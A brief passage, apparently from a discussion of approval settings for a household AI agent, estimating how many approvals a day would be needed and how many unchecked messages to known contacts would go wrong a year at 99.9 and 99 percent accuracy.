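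These settings would require few approvals. Suppose the agent takes 20 actions a day, including three messages to known contacts, one message to a stranger and one purchase. The household would answer two requests a day, which would take about a minute at 33 seconds each. The three messages to known contacts would go out without anyone checking them. If the agent got 99.9 percent of those right, it would send about one wrong message a year. At 99 percent, it would send about 11.
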